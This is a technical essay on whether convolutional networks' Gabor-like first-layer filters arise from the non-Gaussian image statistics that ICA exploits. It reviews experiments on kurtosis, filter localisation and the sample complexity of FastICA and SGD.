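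The 600 components are about 15% of the 4,096 dimensions of a greyscale patch. Since variance falls with frequency, discarding the other components mostly removes fine detail, so ICA can't learn very thin filters. Bell and Sejnowski kept every dimension, and many of their filters were very thin edge detectors. They concede that this partly supports Roland Baddeley's objection that maximising kurtosis would give filters only two pixels wide. The ICA filters therefore resemble AlexNet's partly because discarding components smooths the patches before ICA is applied.

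To support premise 2, Ricci and colleagues also followed the first-layer filters during training. They trained three convolutional networks with different designs, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18, and saved the weights at 50 points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each point they applied every first-layer filter to random ImageNet patches, rescaled its projections to variance one, computed the excess kurtosis and averaged it over the filters. The average started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In snapshots from one of the AlexNet models, rough Gabor filters appeared during the rise and became sharper afterwards.

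With 128 images per step, the rise occurs between about 128,000 and 1.3 million images, or within roughly the first pass through ImageNet. The first layer thus turns towards non-Gaussian projections early in training. This would be expected if the statistics of the inputs shape the filters first and the finer distinctions between classes come later, but other explanations also fit the curve.

One of them involves brightness. The lowest frequencies carry most of the variance in a photograph, so a random filter applied to raw pixels responds largely to the patch's overall brightness. In Bell and Sejnowski's data, the one filter that measured average brightness had a more Gaussian distribution of outputs than the others. Training could therefore raise the kurtosis just by making the positive and negative weights cancel, whatever pattern they form. The PCA waves in the table above had an excess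 kurtosis of 3.74 without resembling Gabor filters. A useful control would measure the kurtosis of PCA waves and of random filters whose weights sum to zero, using the same ImageNet patches and filter sizes. If their kurtosis came close to the plateau, the rise would be weak evidence of Gabor filters.

Even with that control, the evidence would still be a correlation in time. A better test is to change the input statistics and see whether the filters change, which is easier with synthetic data than with photographs.

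### How similar networks are to one another

Premise 1 assumes that the filters of a trained network are fairly stable. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) tested how stable the weights are across filter sizes, datasets and tasks, using versions of VGG-11, a network with eight convolutional layers. For each layer, they computed the eigenvectors of the covariance between weights at different positions within the filters, rather than matching individual filters.

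From the second layer on, Guth and Ménard found almost the same set of spatial eigenvectors whether the filters were 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels and whether the networks were trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. (The CIFAR collections contain colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels.) The set also appeared, slightly distorted, when they assigned the ImageNet labels at random. The first layer had a different set. For Gabor filters in that layer, they rely on earlier work, which they describe as covering a wide range of settings.

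This is weaker support for premise 1 than it may seem. The common set is missing from the only layer relevant to the comparison with ICA. The method is also a kind of PCA, applied to weights instead of pixels, and has the same limitation. Layers with very different individual filters can have the same eigenvectors. For example, if a layer contains Gabor filters at every position, the covariance of its weights is roughly translation invariant, so the eigenvectors are close to waves even though each filter is localised.

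The result with random labels is more informative for premise 2. If a network develops nearly the same spatial eigenvectors when the labels carry no information about the images, the eigenvectors must come mostly from the images and the architecture. But this does not show which statistics of the images matter, and the architecture may contribute a lot.

Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial part of every layer to five of the eigenvectors and their negatives, and trained only the weights that mix channels. (A channel is the map of one filter's outputs as it slides across the image.) The simplified network recovered most of the original performance. They compared the channel weights of different networks after rotating the layers into a common alignment, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected from a random rotation and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Networks trained on different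 photographs had similar channel weights over a range of layers, but the similarity decreased towards the final classifier. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2.

This matters for premise 4 because, if fixed spatial patterns work nearly as well as learned ones, the deeper layers mostly learn how to combine channels. A theory of how edge filters form would not explain that part.

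### Other ways to obtain Gabor filters

Several other methods learn similar filters, so the similarity alone doesn't show that the filters have a similar cause. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014) describes a method that learns to approximate a measure of similarity between patches, with no explicit goal of reconstructing them. On 300,000 whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels, 197 of its 256 filters looked like Gabor filters. *Gaussian-binary Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Modeling Natural Image Statistics* (2014) reports that this type of model, a small probabilistic network with hidden units that are either on or off, learned 196 filters that were fairly similar to those of ICA from 40,000 whitened patches of 14 × 14 pixels.

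The same problem arises in neuroscience, where *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) warns that Gabor-like patterns are not strong evidence that a model matches the biological process. Likewise, the resemblance between a network's filters and those learned by ICA is, on its own, a poor reason to think that SGD on labelled images is doing something like ICA.

These examples are consistent with a weaker version of premise 2 and may even support it. Both methods began with whitened patches, so their Gabor filters must reflect higher-order statistics, whatever the objective was. Perhaps many methods find these filters because photographs have strong non-Gaussian structure and most nonlinear objectives are sensitive to it. But this argument depends on whitening, and networks normally train on images that still have their full covariance structure, so they can also use variance.

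Some evidence suggests that variance could be enough. Heidemann (2006), in *The Principal Components of Natural Images Revisited*, found that the principal components of photographs fall into groups that can form steerable filters. A filter is steerable if one can turn it to any angle by reweighting a few fixed filters. For example, if a and b are the horizontal and vertical versions of a blurred edge detector, then a cos θ + b sin θ detects blurred edges at any angle θ between them. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, cite this work for the more specific claim that when a Gaussian window fades each patch towards its borders, groups of principal components span Gabor-like filters resembling those of ICA. They suggest that pairwise statistics may then be enough to capture what ICA learns from higher-order ones.

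This result depends largely on the window. A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. PCA produces the wave because of translation invariance, but the experimenter supplies the envelope. ICA on unwindowed patches has to find the envelope in the data, and it places filters at many positions, whereas the windowed components all share one centre. The components also only span the Gabor filters, which means that some weighted sums of the components are Gabor filters, but many others are not. PCA does not favour any of these sums if the components in a group have equal variance, and it returns the components themselves if their variances differ.

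Still, a convolutional network resembles the windowed case in that its designers restrict each filter to a small region before training. AlexNet's first-layer filters cover only 11 × 11 pixels, so their localisation is less impressive than that of ICA filters learned from 64 × 64 patches. Windowed PCA does not affect premise 1, because the filters are as similar as before. It weakens premise 2, because a localised, oriented filter is no longer a sure sign that a system has used non-Gaussian structure.

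Passi and colleagues extended the idea to an 11-layer network that learns without labels. Each layer applies fixed wavelet filters (small wave packets similar to Gabor filters), sets negative outputs to zero and then uses PCA to compress the channels. After training on 10,000 images, the last layer responded to features that people could recognise. Participants matched groups of images to the features a channel responded to with 87% accuracy, compared with 68% for an untrained version and 96% for a conventional network trained on ImageNet. The experiment cannot explain where edge filters come from, because the researchers built them in. It also doesn't show that pairwise statistics of pixels are enough to learn deep features, because once a layer has set negative outputs to zero, the covariance of what remains depends on higher-order statistics of the original image.

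### Measuring the resemblance

Most judgements that ICA and network filters are alike, including Ricci and colleagues' own, rest on comparing them by eye. A better test would be to fit a Gabor function to every filter and compare the resulting positions, orientations, frequencies and widths. The study of Boltzmann machines did this for its own filters, estimating their frequency, location and orientation. Doing the same for both ICA and a trained network would show whether the two sets of filters agree in detail or only look broadly similar. It would also show how many filters fit badly, which a selection of good examples can hide.

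In a simpler measurement, small networks showed no clear Gabor structure in their first-layer filters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained networks with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes, using either backpropagation or one of three more biologically motivated learning rules, and compared them with an untrained network. In all five cases, the filters looked like patches of opposing colours. A later reanalysis found that the comparison with brain data in the paper's title depends on the choice of analysis, but the filter measurements use only the weights.

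Leutenegger also scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its Fourier spectrum by the average, so a filter dominated by one frequency scores high. Filters trained with backpropagation averaged 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52), and untrained filters averaged 1.73 (standard deviation 0.45). The difference is small compared with the variation among filters. He acknowledges that the score is crude, but it agrees with what he saw. The untrained filters are random numbers, so their resemblance to the trained ones suggests that training changed the visible structure of the first layer very little.

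Yet the network trained by backpropagation classified 75% of the test images correctly. A network can therefore become reasonably good at recognising photographs without Gabor filters in its first layer, so premise 1 needs conditions on the size and variety of the images, the architecture or the length of training. The length of training alone does not obviously explain the lack of Gabor filters, because forty passes through 8,000 images make 320,000 presentations, within the range where kurtosis rose in the ImageNet networks. However, those networks saw mostly new images and used different settings.

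Leutenegger did not run ICA on patches of the same CIFAR-10 images, in colour and at the size of the network's filters, and whether this counts against the analogy depends on what ICA would produce. If ICA also produced patches of opposing colours, the two methods would still agree, and the data would explain the missing Gabor filters. If ICA produced Gabor filters instead, the network would have learned to classify the images without using their non-Gaussian structure in its first layer, and premise 2 would fail for that network.

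## Controlled experiments on which non-Gaussian statistics produce localised filters

If a network learns localised filters because its inputs are non-Gaussian, it should stop learning them when the inputs become Gaussian, even if every mean and covariance stays the same. A fair test needs a fully connected network, in which every neuron has a weight for every pixel, because a convolutional network's filters are local by design.

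Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a two-layer network on synthetic images. The network learned localised filters from non-Gaussian images but not from Gaussian ones.

### Telling two correlation lengths apart

Their images have 28 × 28 pixels. Each starts as a Gaussian image z, in which the covariance of two pixels at distance r is exp(−r²/ξ²). The correlation length ξ sets how far apart two pixels can be and still tend to have similar values. The image wraps around at its borders, so its statistics are the same at every position. Every pixel then goes through a saturating function:

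x = ψ(gz)/Z(g), with ψ(u) = erf(u/√2).

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at one. The gain g controls how non-Gaussian the image is. When g is small, ψ is almost a straight line and the pixels stay nearly Gaussian. At g = 1 the pixels are uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. At g = 3, a value used in several experiments, the excess kurtosis is about −1.76. At very high gain, the image consists of black and white regions with sharp edges, and the excess kurtosis approaches −2.

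Ingrosso and Goldt trained the network to distinguish images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from images with a correlation length of 5.6 pixels, using SGD with a new image at every step. The network had 100 hidden neurons, and its output was the average of their activities. It classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half the neurons developed localised filters and detected the longer correlation length. The others detected the shorter one, and their filters were sums of a few high-frequency waves.

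The control used Gaussian images with the same covariances as the saturated images in each class. The original images z would not have been a fair control, because saturation changes the covariances. The network did only slightly worse on this task, and its neurons again split into two groups, but all their filters were waves.

The control network's accuracy shows that the task doesn't require localised filters. Covariances are enough to tell the classes apart, but the network's filters changed when the higher-order statistics did. This supports premise 2 more directly than the resemblance between ICA and AlexNet, at least for this task.

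To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR(w) = (w₁⁴ + … + w_D⁴)/(w₁² + … + w_D²)²,

where D is the number of pixels. A filter with a single non-zero weight scores 1, and one with m equal weights scores 1/m. With 784 pixels, a 5 × 5 block of equal weights therefore scores 0.04, whereas a sine wave across the image scores about 0.002. The ratio takes no account of position, so 25 weights scattered over the image would score as high as the block, and one still has to look at the filters. During training, the ratio rose for the localised neurons and stayed close to zero for the others, as it did for every neuron in the control.

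The localised filters also resembled those of a convolutional network. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they had similar shapes, and their centres were spread out to cover the input. A convolutional network trained on the same data learned similar shapes with windows of 9 to 59 pixels.

Ingrosso and Goldt also found some localised filters when they switched to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(u, 0) that many deep networks use, and to the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Training the second layer had a larger effect. Filters became localised early on but later developed a wave component, whereas they stayed localised when the second layer was fixed. Practical networks train all their layers, so the fixed second layer that gave the clearest localisation is an unusual setting.

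### The role of the fourth-order cumulant

The control shows that some higher-order statistic matters, but not which one. To narrow this down, Ingrosso and Goldt studied a single neuron, approximated its activation function by a cubic polynomial and averaged the SGD update over the data. After they dropped a fifth-order term, the weights changed at a rate equal to the average over the two classes of

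(c₂ + c₄q)Cw + c₄ΔT(w, w, w).

Here C is the covariance matrix of the class, q = wᵀCw is the variance of the projection, and c₂ and c₄ are numbers that depend on the neuron's settings (c₂ also depends on the label). ΔT contains the fourth-order cumulant of every set of four pixels. Entry i of the vector ΔT(w, w, w) is the sum of ΔT_abci w_a w_b w_c over all pixels a, b and c.

For Gaussian inputs, ΔT is zero, so only the covariance term remains. Multiplying a wave by C changes its size but not its shape. The weights stop changing only when every wave they contain satisfies the same balance condition. Only a few frequencies can satisfy it, so the neuron's weights end up as a sum of a few waves.

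With non-Gaussian inputs, the weights became more localised as the gain rose. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the cumulant term and kept the covariance term, the weights did not localise at any gain. The fourth-order cumulant is therefore enough to produce localisation in this model, although the approximation omits any higher-order contribution.

The cumulant term also links the neuron to ICA. One can write ΔT approximately as a sum,

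ΔT_abcd ≈ γ₁u₁ₐu₁ᵦu₁꜀u₁ᵈ + γ₂u₂ₐu₂ᵦu₂꜀u₂ᵈ + …,

much as one can build a covariance matrix from its eigenvectors. The vectors u₁, u₂, … are the factors. If the data were a mixture of independent sources with variance one, the addition rule for cumulants would give exactly this form. Each factor would be a column of the mixing matrix, and each γ would be the excess kurtosis of a source. Finding the factors would then be the same as solving the ICA problem.

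In these images, the leading factors and the weights both became localised as the gain rose, and both widened as the correlation length increased. The weights were always somewhat narrower than the factors, which Ingrosso and Goldt attribute to the other class, whose pixels were uncorrelated in this experiment.

The sign of c₄ matters for the comparison with ICA because the cumulant term is proportional to c₄ times the gradient of the projection's fourth cumulant. In these simulations the neuron's bias is −1, which makes c₄ negative, so training pushes the cumulant down. This downward push depends on the bias and is not a general property of gradient descent, since c₄ changes sign at a bias of about ±0.89.

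### How one neuron comes to favour a few pixels

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which pixel distributions lead to localisation. They studied one ReLU neuron without a bias, with output max(w·x, 0), and trained it to give 1 for the longer correlation length and 0 for the shorter. Early in training, its weights follow

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w/√(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

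where τ is the learning rate, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the long- and short-correlation classes, and φ acts on each entry separately. If the pixels have variance one, entry i of the vector inside φ is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's projection. For a correlation a,

φ(a) = E[X erf(aX/√(2(1 − a²)))],

where X is the value of a single pixel in the long-correlation class. Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier. It is the average product of a pixel's value and the sign of the projection, so it measures how consistently the pixel agrees with the neuron's response.

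For small correlations, the amplifier is approximately

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − κa³/6),

where κ is the excess kurtosis of the pixels. Gaussian pixels make φ exactly proportional to a. If κ is negative, the cubic term makes φ grow faster than a, and if κ is positive, it makes φ grow more slowly. The exact formula gives these values:

| Pixel distribution | Excess kurtosis of pixels | φ(0.4) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
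|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued (±1) | −2 | 0.337 | 0.818 | 2.42 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.319 | 0.638 | 2.00 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.300 | 0.554 | 1.85 |

Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so Σ₁w is a smoothed copy of the weights, and a pixel surrounded by large weights has a high correlation with the projection. With two-valued pixels, doubling this correlation multiplies the upward push on the pixel's weight by 2.42. The other term in the equation, −(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, is linear and mainly limits the overall size of the weights. If the weights in one neighbourhood start slightly larger, they therefore grow faster than the rest until they dominate the filter. With Laplace pixels, the push grows less than proportionally with the correlation, so large weights lose this advantage and the filter stays spread out.

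The derivation assumes that, once the value of one pixel is fixed, the rest of the projection is approximately Gaussian. This is reasonable when many weights contribute but fails once a few dominate, so the equation strictly describes only the period before localisation. Even so, in 26 of 28 simulations that used two-valued images and differed only in their starting weights, it correctly predicted the exact pixel where the filter peaked.

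Lufkin and colleagues then varied the pixels' excess kurtosis using two ways of generating images, with 30 random starts for each setting. When excess kurtosis was negative, the inverse participation ratio came close to 1, the value for a single non-zero weight. When it was positive, the ratio was nearly zero. The theory gives no exact threshold, because φ can grow faster than *a* over part of its range and more slowly over another.

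The pattern also held for ten neurons with a fixed second layer. They learned localised filters at a pixel kurtosis of −0.93 and low-frequency waves at 3.28. When the second layer was trained too, the neurons learned a mixture of localised filters and waves at a pixel kurtosis of −1.17.

### Heavy-tailed projections that give waves

Writing out the neuron's loss shows why it depends on the sign of the kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues assume that an image and its negative are equally likely. The mean squared error then simplifies to

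½ − ½E₁|w·x| + ¼wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where E₁ is the average over the long-correlation class. Only E₁|w·x| can depend on anything beyond the covariances, so the neuron is in effect maximising the contrast function G(s) = |s|. For projections with variance one, the average of |s| is 1 for a coin flip, 0.87 for a uniform distribution, 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.71 for a Laplace distribution. For a given variance, training therefore favours flat or two-valued projections over heavy-tailed ones.

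Lufkin and colleagues prove that for elliptical distributions, the neuron's weights can settle only on a sine wave, provided that the ratio of a wave's variances in the two classes differs between frequencies. Elliptical distributions have ellipses as their contours of equal probability, and they include the Gaussian and the much heavier-tailed multivariate Student t distribution. The loss explains this result because it depends only on the covariances when the distributions are elliptical, however heavy the tails are. All projections of an elliptical distribution have the same shape and differ only in scale, so the average of |w·x| is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation in every direction.

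They tested this with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom over 40 pixels, which gives every projection infinite kurtosis. The neuron learned a sine wave with one period across the input. When the inputs were points on the surface of an ellipse, it learned nearly constant weights, which count as a wave of frequency zero. It also learned a wave from a third elliptical distribution. The best-fitting sine waves differed from the learned weights by 4% to 10% of their length.

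ICA would not find localised filters in such data either, because after whitening their distribution is the same in every direction, like that of the Gaussian noise of varying contrast in the previous section. *Natural Image Coding in V1* describes whitened photographs as sharing this symmetry, but this can only be approximately true, because ICA finds preferred directions in them.

The elliptical case is another reason to doubt the ImageNet curve, because its projections can have infinite kurtosis even when every filter is a wave.

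### Where the networks and ICA disagree

On other data, the two methods give different filters. FastICA found localised filters when Lufkin and colleagues ran it on 40-pixel inputs whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. According to their theory, a network trained on such data should learn waves, as their networks did when the excess kurtosis was 3.28. They explain that ICA looks for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, so the sign of the kurtosis does not matter.

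A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that the pixels are independent, with variance one and excess kurtosis κ. By the addition rule for fourth cumulants, the excess kurtosis of a projection is then

kurt(w·x) = κ × IPR(w).

With 40 pixels and κ = 7.66, a single-pixel filter has a projection kurtosis of 7.66 and a wave has about 0.29. With κ = −2, the values are −2 and −0.075. The single-pixel filter's projection is less Gaussian in both cases, so ICA learns that filter. The ReLU neuron learns the filter with the lower kurtosis, which is the single pixel when κ = −2 and a wave when κ = 7.66. The formula is only approximate for the experiments, where neighbouring pixels are correlated, but it explains why ICA and the neuron learn different filters when κ = 7.66.

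This is a problem for premise 2 as stated. The networks respond to non-Gaussian structure, but in these experiments they use it only when the pixels have negative kurtosis. ICA therefore predicts their filters correctly in that case, but not when the kurtosis is positive.

### Projection kurtosis on synthetic images and on ImageNet

Ingrosso and Goldt also tracked the kurtosis of the projections during training, using eight neurons and one-dimensional inputs of 400 pixels. The average for the localised neurons started near zero and fell below it after about 40,000 steps, as the filters became localised. The formula above would suggest this, because the pixels have negative kurtosis and a localised filter's projections retain more of that kurtosis. Ingrosso and Goldt describe the change as an increase in non-Gaussianity and compare it to kurtosis maximisation in ICA. The kurtosis did increase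 in magnitude, but its value fell, whereas it rose in the ImageNet networks that Ricci and colleagues trained.

Isomura and Toyoizumi (2018), in *Error-Gated Hebbian Rule*, report that pixel values in photographs tend to have negative kurtosis, and the four hedgehog pictures they used had values of about −1. The obvious explanation, that photographs have heavy-tailed pixels, therefore seems to be wrong.

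The shape of the filter matters more. A filter whose weights all have the same sign averages neighbouring pixels, so its projections are flat or two-peaked if the pixels are. An edge detector has heavy-tailed projections even when the pixels are two-valued. In the previous section's ring of dark and bright pixels, for example, the excess kurtosis is −2 for the pixels but large and positive for the differences between neighbours.

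The synthetic images contain edges too. At very high gain and a correlation length of 5.6 pixels, the difference between neighbouring pixels has an excess kurtosis of about 9.5. A localised filter for these images can therefore be either a bump, with negative projection kurtosis, or an edge detector, with positive projection kurtosis. The networks trained on synthetic images learned bumps, whereas AlexNet learned edge detectors.

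The difference between the single ReLU neuron and AlexNet remains unexplained. Training would steer the single neuron away from an edge detector, because an edge detector's projections are heavy-tailed and so have a small average |s| for their variance. If the same mechanism operated in AlexNet, it would work against the edge detectors that AlexNet learns.

One possible explanation is that the preferred sign depends on the neuron's nonlinearity and bias. In *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) tested ten unsupervised learning rules on whitened patches of photographs. Each rule changes the weights w in proportion to x f(w·x), with a different function f. Seven of the ten produced localised, oriented filters. Reversing the sign of f in any of these seven gave random-looking patterns, because the rule then selected the projections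 with the lowest kurtosis.

Brito and Gerstner calculated that an S-shaped f favours low kurtosis if it is centred at zero, but heavy tails if it is centred beyond about ±1.2. A rectifier favours heavy tails if its threshold is above zero. The neuron that Lufkin and colleagues analysed had no bias, so its threshold was exactly zero. The first-layer neurons of an image classifier usually have trainable biases, so training could raise their thresholds above zero, where they would favour heavy tails. But Brito and Gerstner used no labels, and labels also affect the update in a supervised network, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

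In an older experiment, Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998) changed the statistics of real photographs. In *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments*, they trained single neurons on patches from 12 natural scenes, deleted the patches that produced the strongest responses and trained again. Deleting about half a percent of the patches visibly changed the filter learned by a rule that maximises kurtosis, whereas it took more than 5% for a rule that maximises skewness. The deleted patches were mostly high-contrast edges, so the filter that the kurtosis rule learns depends on a small number of them.

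After the deletions, the neuron still learned edge filters, but they differed first in position or phase and later in orientation. Blais and colleagues removed exactly the patches that gave the current filter's responses their heavy tails, so the rule would almost certainly produce a different filter. A more informative experiment would delete these patches from the training set of a supervised classifier and check whether its first-layer filters still formed.

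There is also evidence that non-Gaussian inputs are not sufficient to produce localised filters. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop them unless researchers add special regularisation or prune the weights. Photographs are strongly non-Gaussian, so some other condition must be missing. Candidates include the sign of the kurtosis, the labels, the amount of data and the training of later layers.

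Localisation is only one property of a Gabor filter. Lufkin and colleagues found no selectivity for orientation or phase in their model, so it cannot explain the parallel light and dark stripes in AlexNet's filters. They suggest that adding noise to the model might produce orientation selectivity. In simulations, they got filters with separate subfields when they first subtracted the surroundings from each point of the input, as cells in the retina do, but they found this case difficult to analyse.

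## How much data it takes to find a non-Gaussian direction

Premise 3 is that the difficulty of ICA indicates how difficult feature learning is in networks. In the theory behind it, difficulty means sample complexity, which is how the number of examples an algorithm needs grows with the number of input dimensions, d. Finding a single non-Gaussian direction can take from about d to about d⁴ examples, depending on the algorithm. For d = 100, that is about 100 to 100 million examples.

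### The noisy ICA model

Ricci and colleagues prove their results for synthetic data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. Each example starts as

√β ν v + z,

where v is a fixed unit vector called the planted direction, ν is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and β is the strength of the signal. The variance is 1 + β along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so PCA would find v easily. Whitening removes this clue by dividing the component along v by √(1 + β) and leaving the rest unchanged.

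The projection onto v still has a non-Gaussian shape. By the addition rule for fourth cumulants, the coin flip contributes −2β² and the Gaussian noise contributes nothing. Dividing by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis along v:

κ = −2β²/(1 + β)².

This is −0.5 at β = 1 and about −1.76 at β = 15, the β used in the main experiments. As β grows, it approaches −2, the value for a coin flip without added noise.

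An algorithm searching for v has a current guess w, and the overlap α = w·v measures how good the guess is. The projection of the data onto w is α times the planted variable plus √(1 − α²) times a Gaussian variable, so its excess kurtosis is α⁴κ. A random unit vector has an overlap of size about 1/√d, so the projection onto it has only about 1/d² of the planted variable's excess kurtosis.

With d = 100 and β = 1, the overlap starts at about 0.1 and the excess kurtosis at about −0.00005. An estimate of excess kurtosis from n Gaussian numbers has a typical error of √(24/n), so it takes nearly 10 billion examples to bring the error down to 0.00005. Algorithms can need fewer examples if they use more than the kurtosis at a single w, but they all begin with a search phase, in which the overlap stays close to that of a random guess.

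### The information exponent

The same difficulty arises with other contrast functions. To show this, Ricci and colleagues expand the average contrast in Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are

h₁ = s, h₂ = s² − 1, h₃ = s³ − 3s, h₄ = s⁴ − 6s² + 3.

For Gaussian x, the average of hᵢ(w·x)hⱼ(v·x) is zero unless i = j, in which case it is i! αⁱ. The data are not Gaussian, but one can write an average over them as a Gaussian average in which each point has a weight, equal to the density of the data divided by the Gaussian density. Expanding both the contrast function and this weight gives

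E[G(w·x)] = a₀ + a₁b₁α + a₂b₂α²/2! + a₃b₃α³/3! + a₄b₄α⁴/4! + …

Here aₖ is the Gaussian average of G(s)hₖ(s), which depends only on the contrast function, and bₖ is the average of hₖ(v·x) over the data. The mean, b₁, is zero; whitening sets b₂, the variance minus one, to zero; and b₃ is zero because the coin flip is symmetric. The next coefficient, b₄, is the excess kurtosis κ.

The information exponent is the order of the first non-zero term after the constant. It is 4 here as long as a₄ is not zero, which is true for all the usual contrast functions. With G = h₄, a₄ is 24 and the average is exactly κα⁴, which matches the direct calculation. Without whitening, b₂ would be β, and the exponent would be 2 for any contrast function with a second-order part.

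A high exponent makes the average contrast very flat near zero overlap. The slope of α⁴ at α = 0.1 is a thousandth of its slope at α = 1. Squaring the contrast, as in the approximation to negentropy, doubles the exponent to 8 and makes the contrast even flatter there. Ricci and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving out the square, even though one then has to choose whether to maximise or minimise the contrast.

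### One step of FastICA

With the kurtosis contrast and unlimited data, FastICA replaces w with E[x s³] − 3w, which equals κα³v on these data. The result points exactly along v, but from a random start its length is only about |κ|d^(−3/2).

With n examples, the update also contains sampling noise. Each example contributes a random vector with a length of order √d, and averaging n of them leaves noise of order √(d/n). The signal matches the noise when

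d^(−3/2) ≈ √(d/n), or n ≈ d⁴.

The constants raise the requirement further. For the kurtosis contrast, the noise is about √(15d/n), so at β = 1 it equals the signal when n = 60d⁴. For d = 100, that is 6 billion examples.

Ricci and colleagues prove a theorem about the overlap α₁ after the first step. It covers smooth contrast functions with bounded derivatives, such as log cosh and the exponential. The table compares the theorem's result with the rough calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

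| Number of examples | α₁² by the rough calculation | α₁² by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Between d² and d³ | 1/d, as at the start | At most 1/d |
| n = d^(4−δ), with δ between 0 and 1 | d^(−δ) | At most d^(−δ) |
| A fixed multiple of d⁴ | A constant below 1 | Tends to 1 |

In the first row, the update is almost pure noise, so it is no closer to v than a random vector is. The two columns disagree only in the last row, where the theorem seems slightly too strong. At n = d⁴, the squared signal and the squared noise are both of order 1/d³, but the proof treats the noise as negligible. The overlap should tend to 1 only if n grows faster than d⁴.

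This matters little in practice, because a moderate overlap after one step makes the next step much easier. In the experiments with d = 50, β = 15 and the exponential contrast, FastICA recovered the direction within a few steps when each step used d⁴ examples. The rough calculation gives overlaps of 0.14 at the start, 0.33 after one step and 0.98 after two. With d² examples per step, the overlap stayed at the level of a random guess. With d^3.2, recovery was slower and varied a lot between runs.

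The theorem covers only the first step, so it does not prove that FastICA needs d⁴ examples overall. In later steps, the new overlap is roughly α³√(n/d), which is larger than α when α²√(n/d) is above one. From a random start, this happens when n > d³. With a fresh batch of d^3.2 examples at each step, α² would grow from d^(−1) to d^(−0.8), then d^(−0.2), and reach order one at the third step, which fits the slow recovery in the experiment. By this estimate, finding the direction in a single step takes d⁴ examples, but a few steps with slightly more than d³ examples each should also work.

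### Online SGD and its learning rate

Online SGD updates w after every example and never reuses one. Ricci and colleagues apply a theorem by Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues, under which this method needs about d^(k−1) examples when the information exponent k is above 2. The noisy ICA model has k = 4, so online SGD needs d³ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

An equation from Gültekin, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Learning Rate Should Scale Inversely with High-Order Data Moments*, helps to explain the third power. They study online ICA with a cubic update and one non-Gaussian direction. If q = α² and t is the number of examples divided by d, then while q is small,

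dq/dt ≈ 2τ|κ|q² − 15τ²q,

where τ is the learning rate. The first term is the pull towards the planted direction. The second is the overlap lost to noise, because each example also moves w in random directions.

The overlap grows only if q starts above 15τ/(2|κ|). Since a random start has q ≈ 1/d, the learning rate has to be below 2|κ|/(15d). At half this limit, the equation predicts that recovery takes about 10d³/κ² examples, or 42 million for d = 100 and β = 1. About 80% of them go into raising the overlap from 0.1 to 0.2. (This stretches the equation, which assumes a starting overlap that does not shrink as d grows, but it gives the same power of d as the theorem.)

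Gültekin and colleagues varied the distribution of the hidden source by mixing a coin flip with a uniform variable. For each mixture, they calculated the smallest starting value of q from which the algorithm succeeds.

| Source | Excess kurtosis | Minimum q at τ = 0.03 | Minimum q at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −2 | 0.125 | 0.220 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.229 | 0.456 |
| Mixture with the highest moments | −0.75 | 0.480 | No start succeeds |

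The study's table supports the conclusion that a more weakly non-Gaussian source needs a lower learning rate or a better start. The sources with the highest fourth and sixth moments were the hardest to learn, and because every fourth moment in the study is below the Gaussian value of 3, these sources are the closest to Gaussian. The study concludes instead that strong non-Gaussianity makes learning less stable. A large sixth moment would limit the learning rate for heavy-tailed sources, since it adds to the noise once the overlap is high, but none of the study's sources has heavy tails.

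### The limits for any algorithm

With unlimited computation, the number of examples need only grow in proportion to d. Auddy and Yuan (2023) prove this in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* for ordinary ICA, where at most one source is Gaussian. Estimating the source directions with error ε requires about d/ε² examples, and they give a method that achieves this. The method calculates a robust estimate of the fourth moment in as many as 9^d directions, which is about 10⁹⁵ for d = 100, far too many to compute.

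Robust estimates are necessary because the ordinary sample kurtosis is misleading when data are scarce. Auddy and Yuan prove that with far fewer than d² examples, the direction w that maximises sample kurtosis is almost perpendicular to every source. This happens because w can point straight at a single example. The example's projection onto w is then its full length, about √d, and the fourth power of that adds about d²/n to the average. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, one example adds about 10, enough to hide most real sources.

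Practical algorithms must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Auddy and Yuan show that a large class of such algorithms, whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data, needs about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ricci and colleagues give the same quadratic limit for a single planted direction, citing work that includes *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2025).

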